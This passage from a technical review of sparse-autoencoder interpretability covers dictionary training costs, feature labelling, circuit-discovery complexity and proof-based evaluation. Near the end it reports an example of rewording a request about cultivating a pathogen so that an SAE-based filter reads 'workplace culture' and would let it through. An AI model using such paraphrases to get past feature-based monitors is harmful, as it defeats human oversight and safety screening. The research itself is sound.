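The failures at large sizes may also be partly due to a lack of data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training examples throughout. With 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared in only about ten examples, and neither the SAEs nor DL-FISTA found the right directions. By contrast, Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma SAE on 4 billion activations. The result shows that learning a large dictionary from few examples is hard, but it is weaker evidence about the dictionaries that researchers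 use.

On real activations, better inference with a fixed dictionary clearly improves reconstruction, as Vompa found with one of two iterative methods on Qwen. Mendoza-Smith measured how much of the model's predictive performance survives when reconstructions replace the activations. With dictionaries restricted to seven entries per direction, switching from the encoder to orthogonal matching pursuit raised the surviving share from 83 to 90 percent on Qwen2.5 3B and from 61 to 73 percent on Llama 3.2 1B. With 102 entries per direction, the gains were only 1 point on Qwen and 4 on Llama. These results don't establish that the new codes contain the right features, because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

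The two explanations are also hard to separate because an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together. A one-pass encoder works best when the directions barely overlap, so training favours such dictionaries whether or not the underlying features overlap. Costa and colleagues saw this with images of handwritten digits, where their matching-pursuit SAE learned a dictionary with more overlap than the one-pass SAEs did, although the features it selected for any one image overlapped less. In O'Neill and colleagues' artificial data, encoders with a hidden layer also led to dictionaries about 10 percent closer to the true one. Weak inference during training can therefore produce a poor dictionary, and replacing the encoder afterwards does not repair it.

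Even so, replacing both parts does not always help. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab revived KSVD, a twenty-year-old method that alternates between computing codes and updating directions. It roughly matched SAEs on all six measures of a standard benchmark. They suggest both methods may be close to the limit of what is possible. The benchmark might also be too insensitive to detect a difference between them.

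### Whether an algorithm can be too strong

Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs in 2023 partly because they scale easily, and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and could recover features that the model itself cannot access. They argued that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard and that the network is certainly not solving that problem exactly.

NP-hardness doesn't apply directly to matching pursuit or FISTA, which run in polynomial time but aren't generally guaranteed to find the best code for the original problem. Their codes could still include features that the model doesn't use. A neuron in the model's next layer computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function, much as one row of an SAE encoder does. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, interference hides a feature of strength 0.2 from any such readout, but an iterative algorithm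 might recover it. A researcher who then listed that feature as part of the model's reasoning could be wrong.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder to one layer is too restrictive, because a language model's activations result from many rounds of attention and nonlinear computation. Later layers can also combine their readings over several steps, as an iterative algorithm does. This is a fair answer for an encoder with one hidden layer, but it is less convincing for 100 iterations of FISTA, which use more multiplications on a single activation than Gemma 2 9B uses to process the whole token.

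They also cite the high description scores of their hidden-layer encoder on GPT-2 as evidence that stronger encoders do not produce unnatural features. This evidence is inconclusive because a feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it, and Heap and colleagues' SAEs got similar scores on trained and random networks.

The danger is smaller than with the flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained, because FISTA has no weights of its own to fit to the reader's question, and its objective is fixed once the dictionary and λ are fixed. The danger hardly matters for monitoring, which needs only reliable features. To explain the model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes. Each test requires running the rest of the model again, which for an early layer of Gemma 2 9B takes nearly as much compute per token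 as the original pass.

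## Training and labelling the dictionary

Before any of these encoders can run, someone has to train a dictionary and find out what its features mean. Both steps are done only once, but for a full set of dictionaries they can take a noticeable fraction of the resources used to train the model.

### What training consumes

Training an SAE requires running the model on billions of tokens to produce activations. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions that differ only in how many features are active.

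The researchers saved the activations to disk so that they didn't have to run the models again for each SAE. One Gemma 2 9B activation takes 14,336 bytes at 32-bit precision, so 8 billion of them from one place in the network fill about 115 terabytes. The whole project stored about 22 petabytes, but the researchers calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

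Training on an activation takes about six times as many multiplications as encoding it, because the SAE also has to run its decoder and then work out how to adjust every weight. That raises the 19 billion activations in the earlier break-even estimate to about 112 billion. For Gemma 2 9B, the arithmetic comes to roughly the following:

| Features | Multiplications per activation | Activations | Total |
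|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.35 billion | 4 billion | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 billion | 8 billion | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| 1,048,576 | 22.5 billion | 16 billion | 3.6 × 10^20 |

The model uses about 8.3 billion multiplications per token. Training a small SAE therefore takes far less arithmetic than running the model to produce the SAE's training data, while training an SAE with a million features takes more. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, the 131,072-feature SAE processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or about a day for all 8 billion activations.

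In total, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 percent as much compute as training GPT-3 took. Google DeepMind (2024) put the same project at about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Both figures come to roughly 6.5 × 10^22 operations.

Google DeepMind reports that the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), was even larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Some of its dictionaries span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, so a 26-layer model needs decoder weights for 351 pairs of layers. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes skipping inactive features to keep the arithmetic roughly proportional to the number of layers, though the number of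 weights still grows with the square of that number. The team also saved training time by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones, and the dictionaries for chat models from those for the base models.

A university group can train a single dictionary for a small model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training a transcoder for one layer usually took about three hours on one H200 GPU. Trying out different settings on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours. For the evaluation, caching activations for the probing tests alone took about another 75 GPU-hours.

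### How the cost grows with width

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. With more compute, it was best to increase both, but the number of features slightly faster.

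Many of the extra features were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2 percent of the smallest SAE, 35 percent of the middle one and 65 percent of the largest. The largest was eight times as wide as the middle one but had only about four times as many working features.

OpenAI largely fixed this problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-feature SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7 percent of its features were dead. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90 percent of features died in their tests.

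Gao and colleagues also measured how much data a dictionary needs before it stops improving. The number of tokens grew with the dictionary's width *m*, as about *m*^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and *m*^0.65 for models in the GPT-4 family. Since the arithmetic per token grows in proportion to *m*, a dictionary ten times as wide takes 40 to 45 times as much computation to train fully. Gao and colleagues expect the need for data to grow faster eventually, because each token activates only a few features and the number of training examples per feature would otherwise shrink towards zero. Lieberum and colleagues used only four times as much data for dictionaries 64 times as wide, compared with the 12 to 15 times implied by this trend. If the trend holds for Gemma, their widest SAEs could have improved with further training.

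When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Larger models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so training and labelling a dictionary takes more work for larger models as well as for greater accuracy.

### Labelling by language model

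A trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so researchers have a language model label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the pipeline built at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group:

1. Run the model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
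2. For each feature, show Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model and test whether it can predict where the feature is active in other passages.

They estimate that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million features. That looks low, since at the token prices implied by their own scoring estimates, the 40 passages alone would come to about $440 per million. Either way, writing the labels is cheap compared with checking them. These are their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

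| Scoring method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: does this passage activate the feature? | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing: are the right tokens marked? | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation: how strong is the feature at each token, all in one go? | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulation was the earlier standard. Predicting all the strengths at once requires token probabilities, which the providers of the best closed models withhold, so many researchers could use only the slowest version. Fuzzing and detection are cheaper and agreed with human ratings about as well. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Comparing text embeddings costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its correlation with the human ratings was 0.32.

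*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a larger saving for EleutherAI's system, about $1,300 for 1.5 million features compared with $200,000 for earlier methods that used closed models. At the prices in the table, fuzzing and detection with Llama would cost about $19,000 for that many features, so the $1,300 figure is presumably based on far fewer passages per feature. The $19,000 works out to 1.3 cents per feature, a little over half the estimate in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*. At that rate, labelling and scoring 34 million features would cost more than $400,000.

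Wide dictionaries also need more text. Paulo and colleagues found that 30 percent of features in a 131,000-feature Gemma SAE were active fewer than 200 times in their 10 million tokens, and 15 percent were never active. In a 16,000-feature SAE, only about 10 percent were active fewer than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features in the wider dictionary that were never active fell to 1 percent.

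A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and an older scoring method gives the label "stop" a high score for it. Part of the problem is that active passages can be far more common in the test than in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and its label correctly classifies 90 percent of passages in a test where half are active. On ordinary text, using that label to guess where the feature is active would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each correct hit. Testing on inactive passages that are harder to classify would expose this, but finding them takes more work.

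Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that leads Gemma to produce words associated with reputation but activates on text with no simple pattern. They therefore also score labels by changing a feature's strength and checking whether the new output fits the label. Features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent to propose, test and refine each label, which takes several rounds of model calls per feature.

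Using a more expensive labelling model barely improved the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about as well as Llama's, and both were similar to a person's. Labels also have to be paid for only once. EleutherAI and the website Neuronpedia published theirs for several Gemma and Llama dictionaries, so anyone studying those models can start with the weights and labels for free.

### Cheaper dictionaries

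Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, avoid most of the training by building the dictionary out of actual activations. The algorithm goes through a set of texts and uses matching pursuit to try to rebuild each activation from the entries already in the dictionary. If the error is above a threshold, it adds that activation to the dictionary. The token and prompt that produced each entry serve as a rough label for it.

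Training the dictionary took about 1.2 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs used for comparison. Leask and colleagues say that it trains in 1 percent of the time an SAE takes, but their timings for GPT-2 Small, 8 minutes compared with two to eight hours, come to between 2 and 7 percent. They also built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on one consumer GPU, but collected the activations through a separate service because a consumer GPU could not run those models.

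On Pythia models, ITDA dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better than the original ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, they did substantially worse than the available SAEs. The ready-made labels can also mislead. One entry in the Llama 70B dictionary came from the token "a", but it responded most strongly to offers of help with homework, the topic of the prompt it was taken from.

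ITDA also shifts some computation from training to use, because matching pursuit has to search the dictionary repeatedly for each new activation. With the 16,384-feature Gemma dictionary and 100 active features, a search that starts from scratch each time would cancel out the arithmetic saved on training after about 240 million activations. ITDA therefore suits a quick look at a very large model better than continuous monitoring. Leask and colleagues do not recommend it as a general replacement where SAEs already exist.

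Another way to reduce the work is to reuse a dictionary on a different model. Two models trained from different random starting weights may store the same features in different directions, so an SAE for one reads the wrong directions in the other. If the first model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), a quarter turn aligns them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine Pythia-70M models. In most layers, an SAE used unchanged on another model gave worse reconstructions than guessing the average activation. McCann then ran both models on the same batch of text and calculated the rotation that best aligned their activations. After rotation, the SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. A user can multiply the rotation into the encoder's weights once, so it adds no computation per activation.

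The labels do not transfer nearly as well. On the same text, a feature's strengths in the two models correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average after rotation, depending on the layer. On a smaller model, McCann's SAEs explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a feature still means the same thing, and anyone reusing the old labels would have to score them again on the new model. The test covers only models with the same architecture, the largest with 70 million parameters.

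### Dictionary length and code length

A wider dictionary takes more compute to train and more work to label, but it can describe each activation with fewer features. Minimum description length, which Voita and Titov used for probes, compares the two by counting the bits needed to send the dictionary and the codes. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey applied this idea to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), arguing that a good explanation of activations should be short as well as accurate.

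Two published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B make a convenient example. In the measurements of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one with 16,384 features and about 82 active at a time has almost the same reconstruction error as one with 65,536 features and 38 active (0.206 and 0.213). Naming one feature takes 14 bits in the narrow dictionary and 16 in the wide one. Allowing 8 bits for each strength, the codes take

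```
narrow:  82 × (14 + 8) = 1,804 bits per activation
wide:    38 × (16 + 8) =   912 bits per activation
```

Each direction in the dictionary has 2,304 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the narrow dictionary takes 302 million bits and the wide one 1,208 million. The wide dictionary is 906 million bits larger but uses 892 fewer bits per activation, so its total is smaller after about a million activations.

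At the extreme, every activation could have its own dictionary entry. The code then only has to name the entry, which takes 20 bits for a million activations. But the dictionary is now a copy of the data:

| Dictionary | Its length | Codes for a million activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features | 0.30 billion bits | 1.80 billion | 2.11 billion |
| 65,536 features | 1.21 billion bits | 0.91 billion | 2.12 billion |
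| One feature per activation | 18.43 billion bits | 0.02 billion | 18.45 billion |

The code in the last row reproduces the activations almost exactly, unlike the other two, but it is slightly longer than the raw data and explains nothing about them. Gao and colleagues point out that such a code would score perfectly on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, because those measures leave out the length of the dictionary.

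SAE training has the same limitation. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) showed that under the common penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, one feature per activation is an optimal solution if enough features are available. Take the activation (3, 4). Two features along the axes rebuild it with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7. A single feature in the activation's own direction, (0.6, 0.8), rebuilds it with strength 5, for a penalty of only 5. Widening the dictionary therefore keeps splitting features into narrower ones, whether or not the model makes those distinctions.

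Bits are only a rough guide to reading effort. With the wide Gemma dictionary, a reader looks at 38 features per token instead of 82, but the dictionary has four times as many features to label, and training it took about eight times as much computation.

### What more training does not fix

The penalty that favours splitting also makes general features fail to activate on some of their examples. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and being a labrador adds (0, 1). Describing a labrador with both features incurs a penalty of 2, while a single "labrador dog" feature incurs 1.41. Training therefore tends to produce a "dog" feature that does not activate on labradors. Researchers call this absorption. Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. Searching for dogs with the "dog" feature will miss the labradors, and a better optimiser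 makes this more likely. The same theory explains why SAEs learn pairs of features with opposite directions for quantities that are active most of the time.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 3,700 features on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code. A label made on one kind of text can therefore be wrong on another, and a reader with varied material may have to train or label the dictionary more than once.

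Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with the Matryoshka method to reduce such problems. This method requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, which helps preserve general features. The team has nevertheless made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

Other features may be impossible to recover from the activation. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, the last two in opposite directions. If their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the best SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first and the third appears to be absent. No other method could do better from this activation alone, because true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would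 produce the same activation. Cui and colleagues proved that a simplified SAE recovers all the features if they are so rare that two almost never occur together. Activations with 100 active features per token are far from meeting that condition.

Repeating the training also changes which features the dictionary contains. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared only 30 percent of their 131,000 features. At that rate, a second run would leave about 92,000 new features to label, which would cost about $1,200. McDougall and colleagues released several versions of some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, each trained with a different random seed, so users can check whether a finding holds in more than one.

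Developers could instead use pretraining to make a model that is easier to interpret from the start. In 2022 Anthropic tried an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. The share of neurons that people found interpretable rose from 35 to 60 percent with little loss of performance, though the researchers suspected that SoLU made some other features harder to find. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers of November 2025 go much further and set nearly all of the model's weights to zero. The circuits that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar performance. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. Training a dictionary for an existing model takes far less compute.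 All of Gemma Scope, for example, took about 15 percent of the compute used to train one 9-billion-parameter model.

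## Finding and checking circuits in the new units

A labelled dictionary shows which features are active, but not how the model gets from those features to its output. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units that accounts for some behaviour. The units can be neurons or dictionary features. Circuits made of features should be easier to read because each feature has a description, but they aren't necessarily easier to find, since there are usually more features than neurons to search through.

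### How hard the search is in general

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed these searches in multilayer perceptrons. They call a circuit sufficient if it still produces the network's output when the analyst removes every other neuron. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the useful question is whether a small part is too. Each search has a local version, which considers one input, and a global version, which considers every possible input.

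| Query | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Are some *u* or fewer neurons sufficient? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some *u* or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying *u* or fewer activations from a run on another input reproduce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any *u* neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
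| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it fails without | Polynomial | Open |
| Find neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial | Open |

For one input, checking a proposed circuit takes a single run of the network. Finding one is harder, since there are about 10^29 ways to choose ten neurons out of 3,584. In the global version, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because the analyst has to rule out failure on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

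Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, its weights and the circuit itself are all small. Only the width of the hidden layers has to grow for the problem to be hard, and a dictionary increases that width.

Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or any chosen percentage, of the smallest. Algorithms that may occasionally be wrong face similar limits. For a single input, an analyst can translate the problem into Boolean satisfiability and use existing solvers, which often handle large practical cases. The global version has no efficient translation of this kind unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same.

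### Removing units one at a time

Many automated methods start from the whole network and remove any unit that the behaviour doesn't seem to need. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to show how such a search can get stuck. A network reads two bits, x₁ and x₂, and computes six units:

```
unit 1: x₂        unit 2: x₁        unit 3: x₁
unit 4: x₁ ⊕ x₂   unit 5: x₁ ⊕ x₂   unit 6: x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0
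```

The symbol ⊕ gives the parity of two bits, and the output is the parity of all six units. Units 2 and 3 cancel, as do units 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂. Four different circuits are minimal in some sense:

| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| All six units | Removing unit 1 breaks it, though removing unit 6 does not (quasi-minimal) |
| Units 1 to 5 | Removing any single unit breaks it (locally minimal) |
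| Units 2 and 4 | Removing any group of units breaks it (subset-minimal) |
| Unit 1 | No sufficient circuit is smaller (cardinally minimal) |

A search that tries removing one unit at a time drops unit 6 and then stops at units 1 to 5, because it never tries removing a pair that cancels out, such as units 2 and 3. Units 2 and 4 also form a correct circuit, but an analyst who found that circuit would describe a different computation from one who found unit 1.

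The weakest kind of circuit takes few tests to find. Adolfi and colleagues' algorithm puts the units in a list and looks for a point where removing all the earlier units preserves the output, but removing one more changes it. Each test halves the part of the list left to search, so 16,384 units take 14 tests and 3,584 neurons take 12. The resulting circuit contains one unit that it certainly needs, but it may also contain thousands that it doesn't. Making sure that every remaining unit is needed can take a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of units.

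Arthur Conmy and co-authors published a popular automatic method in 2023. It removes components one by one if doing so has little effect on the output. The method runs in polynomial time, so it can't find the smallest circuit in every case unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results often include unnecessary parts and change with the settings.

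### Whether features make the search easier

Inserting SAEs into a network produces a new network whose units are the features, and which still consists of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. One valid but useless dictionary copies every neuron of a ReLU layer, which leaves the original network unchanged. An algorithm that quickly found small circuits for every network and every dictionary would therefore also do so for every ordinary network, so the worst-case hardness that Adolfi and colleagues proved carries over directly.

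The proof leaves open how hard the search is with trained dictionaries. Sparsity is a good reason to consider the conjecture that they make it easier. Suppose the analyst wants a circuit of ten features from one layer, for one input on which 100 of the 16,384 features are active. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, since its strength is already zero, so the analyst can ignore the other 16,284. This reduces the number of possible circuits from about 4 × 10^35 to 1.7 × 10^13. That is still too many to test one by one, but far fewer than the 10^29 sets of ten neurons.

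The reduction is smaller across several layers, because removing an early feature can activate a later one that it had been suppressing. The analyst therefore can't ignore features that were inactive in the original run. The reduction also doesn't help much with global circuits, since different inputs activate different features.

A dictionary also changes the question, from finding a small circuit of neurons to finding a small circuit of features. The earlier result that a polynomial-time encoder cannot make a hard question tractable therefore doesn't settle whether a dictionary helps. If a behaviour depends on one weighted sum of 3,584 neurons, the smallest circuit of neurons may need all of them, while a circuit of features needs only one if the dictionary has a feature for that sum. But training may not find that feature.

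Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give conflicting results or find unfaithful circuits. Most of this evidence concerns neurons and attention heads, so it applies less strongly to dictionary features.

Some researchers have tried to choose a basis specifically to make interactions simple. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noted that many different weights can implement the same function. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and the next unit needs twice that value. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all work, so a circuit diagram drawn from the weights may show one link or two for the same function. Their Interaction Basis removes such redundancy by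 looking for linear dependences among a layer's activations, and among the gradients that measure how the activations affect the output. They gave some evidence that this would make links between layers sparser. A later version, the Local Interaction Basis, helped on small models but did not substantially improve results on language models.

### What practical searches cost

The most direct way to find the links between features is to change one feature and observe the effect on another. Two layers with 16,384 features each have 268 million possible links. Testing each link with a full run of Gemma 2 9B would take about 2 × 10^18 multiplications for a single token, more than it takes to train one of these dictionaries. Testing only the links between 100 active features in each layer would take 10,000 runs. Attribution patching avoids most of this work by using gradients to approximate all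 the effects from a few passes through the model.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without interventions. It runs the model once on a set of texts and records the activations. It then fits a linear regression that predicts each unit from units in earlier layers, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and treats two units as linked if the weight between them is not zero. For features, the computation grows with the number of recorded examples and the square of the dictionary's size, so each pair of layers takes about 21 times as much computation with 16,384 features as with 3,584 neurons.

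Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known. They measured error as the number of links that would have to change to turn the circuit it found into the true one.

| Method | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 s |

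CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the best alternative and took a third of the time. But this test used the models' ordinary components, so it doesn't measure how much time CircuitLasso would save on dictionary features.

The main timing comparison for features used a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. The aim was to find and remove the SAE features responsible. On Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso selected 59 candidate features in 107 seconds, while SHIFT, which relies on interventions, selected 71 in 908 seconds. After the researchers removed the gender-related features and retrained the classifier, it was 96.9 percent accurate with CircuitLasso and 96.0 percent with SHIFT. But the task only required ranking features in one layer, which is much easier than tracing a circuit through several. The times also exclude reading the candidates' descriptions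 to decide which ones concerned gender.

Regression also doesn't show whether one feature influences another or merely occurs in the same sentences. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words like "himself", a connection that Yin and colleagues attribute to the two often occurring together. For a causal explanation, an analyst still has to test the links by intervention, but only the few that the regression selected.

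### Checking a circuit on inputs nobody tried

A circuit that works on a sample of inputs may still fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues check for this with a neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. The search removes a unit only if the proof succeeds.

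They compared this with testing on sampled inputs, using small image classifiers:

| Dataset | Sampled: time | Sampled: robust | Proved: time | Proved: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 19% | 612 s | 100% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 47% | 2,971 s | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 28% | 991 s | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 10% | 180 s | 100% |

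The proved circuits were only slightly larger, for example 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 on MNIST, so they were almost as easy to read. But producing them took thousands of times as much computation. Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, so the same guarantee isn't available for those models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees to pretrained transformers, but for narrower claims, such as which tokens an attention head attends to most on inputs close to a given one.

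Circuits built from dictionary features need a further check, because the dictionary only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that small changes in wording can considerably change which features are active. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for biological cultures. After a slight paraphrase, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, and someone who relied on them would have let the request through.

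In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed about nine of an SAE's 20 strongest features, averaged over layers. In Gemma 2 2B, it changed two or three. Some of this comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 also changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of these edits.

Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the activation for any mixture of synonyms. In GPT-2, both this bound and the largest errors they found grew in later layers. Using the verifier's bounds to train an SAE reduced the bound at one layer by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay the same. They checked each layer separately because the verifiers do not scale to the full model.

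### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

An analyst who understands how a model works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to measure understanding. A good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound, meaning a guaranteed accuracy close to the true one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can grade any explanation of a model's causal mechanism, however an analyst found it, for accuracy and simplicity together.

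Someone who doesn't understand how a model works can prove its accuracy only by running it. Running it on half of the possible inputs can prove an accuracy of at most 50 percent, and proving its full accuracy requires running it on all of them. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs for 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task with 16.8 million possible inputs.

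The models have one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually wins. The proofs use this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only simple inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

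The middle proof relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more complicated inputs built from them. That makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The shortest proof groups cases together and assumes the worst within each group, rather than checking every combination of three numbers, which loses much of the guarantee. Proving 70.2 percent by running inputs would still take about 47 million times as many operations.

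Assuming the worst case for each part of a model separately can give a poor bound even when the model works well. Suppose one part contributes 10 to the right answer in case A and 0 in case B, and another part contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can only guarantee 0, because it combines two cases that can't occur together. Moving the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the minimum raises the guarantee to 10. Without this step, the shortest proof above guarantees only 34.9 percent.

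The quality of the explanation also matters when proofs are equally long. Some of the proofs treat the model's attention scores as if they depended only on the size of each number. The more closely a model fit this assumption, the higher the accuracy those proofs guaranteed.

The approach that worked for one small attention head is difficult to extend to large networks because small errors accumulate. Errors with random signs largely cancel, as interference in superposition does, but without information about the signs, a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors add up. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the proved limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

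Running the network on every input soon becomes impractical, though. With ten numbers per input instead of four, it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 80 times what training GPT-3 took. Short proofs would be very valuable here, but a proof's length measures only the work of checking it. Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the length doesn't include the time spent studying the network or training a dictionary to use in the proof. A short proof can therefore take a very large one-off effort to produce.

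### Turning a dictionary into a proof

Gross and his collaborators have also tried to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that uses one sparse code to reconstruct activations at several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains how this would work in principle:

1. Encode every example and use the code to reconstruct the final layer, which gives the performance the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
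2. Measure the reconstruction error at the first layer.
3. Bound how much each layer can enlarge the error it receives, and add the new error that arises there.
4. Use the resulting limit at the final layer to correct the performance from step 1.

If each layer can double an error, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024. The new errors in step 3 arise partly because the proof handles each feature separately, even though features can interact. Suppose one feature contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1.5. Separately, they give outputs of 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but together they give 0.5. A circuit has to explain this difference of 1.5, because a list of active features doesn't.

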